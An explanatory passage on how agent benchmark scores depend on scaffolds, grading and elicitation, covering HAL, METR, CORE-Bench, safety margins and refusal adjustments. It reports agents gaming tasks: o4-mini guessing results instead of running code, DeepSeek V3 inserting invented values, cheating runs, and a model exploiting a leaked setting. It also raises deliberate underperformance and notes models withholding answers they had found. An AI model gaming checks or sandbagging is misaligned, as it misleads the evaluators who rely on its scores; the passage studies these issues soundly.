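The engineers' experience and METR's result can both be right. A product can make programmers much more productive by showing them changes clearly and responding well to their corrections, without improving what the model does alone. METR's earlier trials also found no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, or from Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

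However, METR's result supports a common scaffold less than it first appears to, because METR did not use the same scaffold for both models. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and METR used the better scaffold for each model in the main comparison. METR therefore tested whether a native scaffold beats the better of two general ones. Running both models in ReAct could still have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage.

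METR still chooses a scaffold for each model separately, and the options now include Claude Code and Codex, so two models on the same chart may have run in different scaffolds.

Repeating the comparison with newer models would be harder. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, well within the range that METR's tasks covered. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, so two scaffolds could differ a lot beyond that point without the test detecting it. The problem extends beyond scaffolds. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

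### How training could tie a model to its scaffold

Developers train models to act as agents partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. If all these attempts take place in the developer's own scaffold, the same reward reinforces both programming skill and habits that work in that scaffold, such as calling a tool by its exact name, writing edits in the format the tool expects, or relying on the scaffold to summarize old messages.

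Some of these habits fail in another scaffold, where the model may call a tool that does not exist or depend on a summary that never arrives. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose lacks, although nobody has shown that training in a particular scaffold caused this. Training in many scaffolds would weaken such habits, because only behavior that works in most of them would earn a consistent reward.

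Comparing a model's scores in two scaffolds is not enough to detect this kind of dependence, since the native scaffold may simply be better. Testers would need the model both before and after the training. If M is the earlier version, M′ the later one, H_N the native scaffold and H₀ another scaffold, the dependence that the training added is

D = [B(M′, H_N) − B(M, H_N)] − [B(M′, H₀) − B(M, H₀)],

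with the same budget throughout. If training raises the score by 20 points in the native scaffold and 5 points in the other, D is 15. The model has become better in both, but a comparison in H₀ will miss most of the improvement. If the second bracket is negative, the training has made the model worse outside its own scaffold.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex are close to such a pair. METR has tested GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, so running GPT-5-Codex in the same two scaffolds would give a rough estimate of D.

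Without that experiment, the evidence is indirect and mixed. OpenAI has described GPT-5.3 as optimized for coding "in Codex or similar environments", which suggests training for a family of scaffolds rather than just one. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores covered earlier, every OpenAI model did better in Codex than in Terminus 2. But GPT-5.3-Codex gained 10.6 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 22.5. If specialized training were the main cause, one would expect GPT-5.3-Codex to gain more. However, it started from a higher score and had less room to improve. METR's trial of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex also counts against a strong dependence on the scaffold.

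Even a moderate dependence on the scaffold would matter commercially. HAL's developers point out that a company that trains models can fit them to its own scaffold, while an outside company has to keep adapting its scaffold to each new model. This gives model developers more influence over the products built on their models and makes it harder for customers to switch models. A leaderboard with a common scaffold also has to keep adapting that scaffold to new models.

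### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also look fair because it leaves the models nothing to do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, from September 2026, shows this with ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent system collects trade records from a simulated data service. The service returns the records page by page and sometimes fails. The agent system has to retry after errors, fetch every page, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest.

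In the original scaffold, fixed code did all of that, and the model only filled in a few blanks. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Two much weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, received identical scores on every run of one task.

The grading was faulty as well. It checked the format of the submission and the system's report of its own work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records.

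The researchers then moved the work from the scaffold to the model and graded the records themselves. They used the F₁ score, which combines precision P (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct records that the system submitted):

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

To separate the two problems, they ran seven models five times in each scaffold on a task with duplicate records, and graded every run both ways. The average scores with the corrected grading were as follows.

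| Model | Scaffold does the work | Model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Correcting the grading alone did not change the ranking, because all seven models submitted identical records in the original scaffold. Changing the scaffold alone was not enough either, because the old grading gave Llama 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong.

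In a larger test with eight models and five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and Qwen. But the zeros arose partly because the new, bare scaffold required the model to write out the whole cleaned set of records itself. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in an intermediate scaffold that saved them for it, but submitted an empty file in the bare one. Its zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles errors. The researchers left out a sixth task because its 750 records were too long for any model to submit in one reply.

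The intermediate scaffold left the model one relevant decision, whether to retry or skip after an error. No model chose to skip in any of the 120 runs, so that decision could not distinguish between the models.

The paper turns this into a condition for interpreting scores. Let D_claimed be the set of decisions that a benchmark claims to test, and D_model the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. The score can describe the model's ability only if

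D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

meaning that the model makes every decision that the benchmark claims to test. If the scaffold makes some of them, testers can hand them back to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

This evidence comes mostly from one artificial benchmark that the researchers knew to be flawed, and few scaffolds take over as much of the task as this one did. The paper's small test on tau-bench is closer to ordinary practice. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of its four scaffolds and finished last of three models in another. With 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, the differences were not statistically significant.

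The condition is still useful for judging a proposed common scaffold, because ties between models are sometimes taken as a sign of fairness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found similar pass rates for two models in most scaffolds, but it leaves open whether the models were equally good or the test was too insensitive to show a difference. Where the task allows it, running a script with no model is an easy way to check. If the script does nearly as well as the best model, most of that model's score comes from the scaffold.

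### What would reconcile HAL and METR

The results conflict most sharply for Opus 4.5. With this model, Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by 36 points but was no better than ReAct. The simplest explanation is that CORE-Agent was a poor scaffold for Opus 4.5 and ReAct was a good one. If so, the model did not require Claude Code in particular, only a scaffold that didn't hinder it.

The tasks may also have contributed. Every CORE-Bench task involves getting someone else's code to run, so a single weakness in the scaffold, such as poor handling of failed installations, can make an agent fail many tasks. METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the same weakness would affect a smaller share of them.

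METR adjusts its chosen scaffold to remove spurious failures before the main test. HAL had less room for such repairs because it aimed to run many models in a standard setup. METR's choice between two scaffolds explains less, because HAL also had two general scaffolds for CORE-Bench, and Opus 4.5 did even worse in the other one, at 33% or less.

Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in ReAct could separate these explanations at little cost. A score near 78% would mean that CORE-Agent was at fault. A score near 42% would mean that Claude Code has something this kind of task requires, and METR's result would then have little bearing on CORE-Bench. Testers could also remove only CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which would test HAL's second hypothesis directly. They should do the same runs with Opus 4.1, several times each, because the original reversal depends so much on one of its scores.

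Testers would need to run GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code to find out whether it suits Claude models in particular or is just a better scaffold for this work. If those models also gained about 36 points, Claude Code would be a good common scaffold for CORE-Bench, despite being one company's product. If only the Claude 4.5 models gained that much, the case for co-training would be much stronger.

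Until someone runs these tests, leaderboard operators can at least check their common scaffold whenever a new generation of models is released. CORE-Agent showed no obvious problem until Opus 4.5 scored below its predecessor. Running each new model in a second, very different scaffold on a few dozen tasks would catch a mismatch of that size, though not one of 5 or 10 points. If the two scores differ widely, the operators can publish both, and they should then make the second scaffold available for every developer's models.

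## Whether a score is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The 42% was a fair measurement of the first agent system, but a low score in one scaffold doesn't show how much more the model can do. A properly measured high score is stronger evidence of the model's ability.

### Reachable capability

A model's reachable capability on a benchmark is its highest true success rate in any scaffold within a stated budget:

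C(M, b) = max over H of B(M, H, b).

The true success rate is B itself, which a reported score only estimates.

The maximum covers only scaffolds that someone could build without seeing the test tasks or their solutions. Otherwise, a scaffold could contain the answers, and every model would reach 100%. A scaffold that meets this restriction may still contribute much of the performance, so C describes what people could achieve with the model rather than what the model does unaided. Safety evaluators usually want to know what people could achieve with it.

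Because C is a maximum, no single scaffold can exceed it:

B(M, H, b) ≤ C(M, b).

If an agent system truly solves 60% of the tasks, the model's reachable capability is at least 60%, even if the scaffold is poor. A larger budget can't lower that capability, because a scaffold can stop at the old limit. But a particular scaffold can do worse with more resources. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons on HAL, although most of those scores came from single runs.

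### What a sound lower bound assumes

To treat a score as a lower bound, testers have to assume that:

- the grading is valid, so that an accepted answer is really correct;
- no answers leaked into the model's training data, the scaffold or the environment;
- the agent system took no shortcuts around the work that the task is supposed to test;
- there were enough runs to keep chance errors small.

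If an agent system solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points and the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 52%. The testers can claim a success rate of at least 52%, not at least 60%.

The other three assumptions rule out errors in the system's favor. Errors against it, such as a crashed browser or a grader that rejects correct answers, make the score too low, so it is still a lower bound, but a looser one.

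HAL's logs contain errors of both kinds. Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search for behavior that researchers describe. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, they found eight cases where an agent came across the correct answer in a public copy of the dataset or in a research paper. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer and carried on without it. In another, GPT-4.1 found it in a paper's summary and decided to solve the task anyway. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether the answer still influenced what the model did next.

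The shortcuts on CORE-Bench are clearer. In one run, o4-mini guessed a paper's results from prior knowledge instead of running the code, and in another it looked up an axis label in the plotting code without producing the figure. After a script kept failing, DeepSeek V3 inserted invented values into the file. If an answer like this happens to be right, the grader gives it the same credit as a real reproduction.

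The leak in the tau-bench scaffold that HAL discarded was more serious because the scaffold's prompt contained test tasks, which affected every run. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository, and Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs before the log search revealed the leak. Its scores are not a lower bound on reachable capability, because the definition excludes scaffolds built from the test tasks.

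A log search can also miss shortcuts. When the researchers checked samples of flagged runs by hand, they agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many shortcuts Docent missed, so a transcript without flags is only weak evidence that the run took no shortcuts.

Other faults found in the logs lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a missing file or a package it could not import. On AssistantBench, an agent that can't find the answer is supposed to leave its reply blank, but the scaffold's instructions were to give an answer marked as unsuccessful, so the benchmark graded some explanations for not answering as answers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that removing an obstacle might lead to success or only to the next failure, so nobody knows how much higher the scores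 would have been.

Leaks also affect newer tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI also tested Astra on vulnerabilities disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, which are a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones. Astra still ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorized vulnerabilities alone do not explain its lead.

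A leak can be as small as the name of a setting. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind, without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that exactly one did from a setting in the environment with "single_true" in its name. If picking the right candidate solves the task, guessing would then score about 20%, two-thirds of OpenAI's 30% threshold. Astra itself scored 0.0%, so the hint did not inflate its result.

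### The bias of a reported maximum

A score can satisfy the first three assumptions and still be too high if testers tried several scaffolds and reported only the best result. Suppose five scaffolds each have a true success rate of 60% and testers run each on 100 tasks.

The size of the bias follows from the standard error, σ:

σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points.

On average, the largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore about

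60 + 1.16 × 4.9 ≈ 66%.

With ten scaffolds, the reported maximum would be about 68%, and with forty, about 71%. None of these scaffolds has a true score above 60%, so a reader who takes the reported maximum as a lower bound will be wrong more often than not.

The calculation assumes that the five errors are independent, as they would be if testers drew a new set of 100 tasks for each scaffold. In practice, they usually run every scaffold on the same tasks. If the set happens to be easy, all five scores rise together, which makes all of them too high but doesn't help one scaffold beat another. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the expected best score becomes

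60 + 1.16 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ).

Suppose the agent systems solve about 61 of the tasks 95% of the time and the other 39 only 5% of the time. The average is still about 60%, but most outcomes are nearly certain, and ρ is about 0.8. The expected best score falls to about 62.5%. If the outcome of every task were certain, all five scaffolds would get identical scores and choosing the best would introduce no bias.

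The bias also shrinks when one scaffold is much better than the rest, because that scaffold will score highest with or without luck. The bias is largest when the candidates are nearly equal, which is also when the choice between them matters least for performance.

Rerunning the best-scoring scaffold on fresh tasks removes the bias from selecting it. If there are no fresh tasks, testers can use a stricter lower confidence limit. For a best score of 66%, the ordinary one-sided 95% limit is about 58%. If they tried five scaffolds, the correction is to use a 99% limit for each, which lowers the limit for the best score to about 55%. This correction works even when the errors are correlated, but only if the testers count every scaffold they tried.

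Taking the best result on each task separately is much worse than taking the best overall score. If five scaffolds each have an independent 60% chance on a task, the chance that at least one solves it is

1 − (1 − 0.6)⁵ ≈ 99%.

A table built this way would suggest near-perfect performance, although no scaffold solves more than 60% of the tasks in a single attempt.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it built a composite like this, an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of that difference is probably real, since agents have different strengths. But METR warned that the composite is "significantly biased upward", because taking the best result on each task favors lucky runs and may include runs that cheated. METR used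 it only to judge how long a time horizon its tasks could measure.

### Why failures do not give an upper bound

To release a model without extra safeguards, a developer may need to show that its reachable capability is below some threshold T, or C(M, b) < T. Failed attempts cannot prove this upper bound. Enough failures can put an upper limit on B(M, H, b) for the scaffold that the testers used, but the model may do better with another scaffold.

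GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity tests illustrate the problem. The security company Irregular ran the model on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra the standard Codex scaffold, its Ultra reasoning setting, web access and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

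The two groups may have used different targets, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to scaffolds alone. Still, anyone who had treated Irregular's failures as an upper bound would have underestimated Astra. OpenAI needed only a lower bound to place Astra at the Critical level and add safeguards, so the successes were enough.

Failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have tried hard to draw it out in several different ways. If each new improvement raises the score less than the last, a large hidden ability becomes less likely, though not impossible. To judge how much less likely, testers need to know how much further work usually raises scores.

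### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure this by testing a series of agents on 195 fairly easy tasks. It gave each agent up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point performance had leveled off. The first agents in the series used METR's basic scaffold with successive versions of GPT-4, starting with the raw model before post-training (the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things). The later agents used the latest version of GPT-4 with improved scaffolds.

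| Stage | What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 | Starting point, with a worked example in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 from June 2023 | OpenAI's post-training | 30% ± 6 |
| METR's best agent | Better prompts and tools; a second model picked the best of eight proposed actions | 38% ± 6 |

METR reports that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. (The rounded rates in the table differ by 25.) METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

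METR concluded that evaluators should not assume a raw model's score shows what the model could do. It also concluded, more tentatively, that dramatic gains are hard to achieve once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent.

The second conclusion rests on limited evidence. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their margins are consistent with a gain of about zero to 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. It left several obvious techniques untried and expected "substantial headroom to remain". Its tasks were also not dangerous, and developers may have optimized less for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy gains on them. However, METR picked tasks that it expected to separate these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which could have made the gains look too large.

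The 8 points should not be used as a general estimate of how much a better scaffold would add to a score. Newer models might gain less because developers now train them much more heavily to act as agents, but Opus 4.5 was trained this way and still gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when the scaffold changed.

### How evaluators set safety margins

Since testers cannot prove an upper bound, they add a margin to the measured score. In a simple version, S is the score, e is an allowance for better elicitation, and g is the progress expected before the next test. The model passes if

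S + e + g < T.

Suppose the threshold is 60%, the score is 35% and the expected progress is 10 points. With an allowance of 8 points, as in METR's 2024 experiment, the total is 53%, which is below the threshold, so the model passes. With an allowance of 36 points, as on CORE-Bench, the total is 81% and the model fails. The result depends on the allowance, and testers have much less evidence about its size than about the score.

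The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, requires signatories to apply a margin. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, the chance that someone gets around the safeguards, and how accurate similar past assessments have been. Signatories must explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. The chapter sets no number, which makes sense given how much the gains differ between tasks, but two developers could therefore apply very different margins to the same score.

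In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind planned regular "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold low enough to trigger if a model might reach a dangerous capability level before the next round. It aimed to give the model suitable scaffolding in these tests, and to test more often or move the threshold if progress sped up. Google DeepMind (2025) described its September revision of the framework as building on the same early-warning tests.

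In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated a margin for future progress. It resampled its data to get many plausible values for the model's current time horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It then projected each pair of values six months ahead, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had used similar models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR judged this to be below the level needed for the catastrophic risks under study.

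METR checked elicitation separately by trying Codex and a simple scaffold that compresses old context automatically. Both appeared to do worse than its default scaffold. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours and 28 minutes, and counting cheating runs as successes raised it to 3 hours and 50 minutes. These corrections are small compared with the fivefold margin for progress, so the conclusion depends mainly on the trend continuing. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

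The conclusion also depends on the developer's assurances. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. An outside evaluator has few alternatives, because only the developer knows which methods have worked inside the company.

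### Counting refusals as successes

Refusals create another gap between a score and what a model can do. If a model declines to answer a question about viruses, the grader marks the question wrong, even though the model may know the answer. For GPT-6 Astra's tests of laboratory knowledge, OpenAI counted refusals as successes and called the resulting score a "conservative upper bound on performance".

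| Test | Score | With refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjusted score counts refusals as correct answers. This changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused far more often than on the others. It answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and refused 26.7%, so its adjusted score is 90.0%.

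SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions and reports c / (1 − r). On the tacit knowledge test, this method would give about 86%, still above the threshold. It estimates what the model would score if the refused questions were as hard for it as the ones it answered. This may be more accurate than assuming the model would answer every refused question correctly, but the estimate could be too low, so it is not an upper bound.

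OpenAI's adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals. It is the highest score that the same agent system could have reached if it had refused nothing and given the same answers to every other question. It does not account for questions that the model got wrong but might get right with better elicitation, such as better tools, more attempts or fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same system card, where it describes its evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities.

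If a model can underperform on purpose without the testers noticing, even a low score after extensive elicitation is weak evidence of low ability.

The missing margin made little difference for the four tests in the table, because OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry anyway. The margin matters more for the Critical level, which OpenAI concluded Astra had not reached. For that level, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

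Removing the refusals did not always raise the score. On a test about how mutations change a protein's function, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. Astra came closest to a threshold on a test of predicting how well variants of a viral shell assemble, where it scored 0.528 against 0.600. A modestly better scaffold might close a gap of that size. But OpenAI based its decision on four tests, and Astra was much further from the threshold on the other three. OpenAI set all four thresholds provisionally, with advice from outside experts, so the thresholds are uncertain as well as the scores.

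### What a score means for a buyer

A company choosing a product wants to know how often a particular agent system will succeed at the company's own work, and does not need to know the model's reachable capability. The score is an estimate of that success rate and can be too high or too low.

A benchmark score can overstate how well an agent does real work, because benchmark tasks are tidier. METR has found that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding tasks still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In early 2025, METR also found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source developers who used AI. METR therefore treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world performance. The same score can be a lower bound on what the model could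 achieve on the benchmark and a rough upper bound on how well it does real work.

The score can also be too low. A company's software may work more reliably than the test environment, and its staff can answer questions or correct an agent partway through a task. AssistantBench also includes an instruction not to guess, which a buyer could remove. Kapoor and colleagues found that, given this instruction, some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even when they had found the right information.

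A success rate also leaves out how much harm each failure does. On tau-bench, in the scaffold with the leaked examples, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a simulated customer with a budget of $1,000. Many benchmarks give such a run zero, the same score as a run that stops and asks for help.

Two booking agents that each succeed 70 times out of 100 would tie on a leaderboard, even if one's failures cost far more than the other's. Suppose that passing a failed booking to a member of staff costs $5 and a wrong purchase costs $500. If the first agent always stops when it gets stuck, its 30 failures cost $150. If the second stops 27 times and makes three wrong purchases, its failures cost $1,635.

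The company could learn much of this from a trial on its own tasks, with the scaffold, permissions and budget it plans to use. With 50 tasks and a success rate of about 60%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate two close competitors, but it would often be enough to show that a system does much worse than its leaderboard score. The company could also see from the transcripts what kinds of mistakes the system makes.

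| Question | Suitable score | Valid inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models does better in this scaffold? | Both models in the same scaffold with the same budget | A ranking for that scaffold and budget |
| Can this model do the task at all? | A checked success in any scaffold, without leaks or shortcuts | Yes, within the budget used |
| How well can this model do with the best scaffold known? | The best scaffold's score on fresh tasks, with a lower confidence limit | Its reachable capability is at least as high as that limit |
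| Is this model below a dangerous level? | The score after strong elicitation, adjusted for refusals, plus a safety margin | Probably, if the margin is large enough; testing cannot prove it |
| Will this product work for our company? | The score of that exact agent system, followed by a trial on the company's own tasks | An estimate that may be too high or too low |
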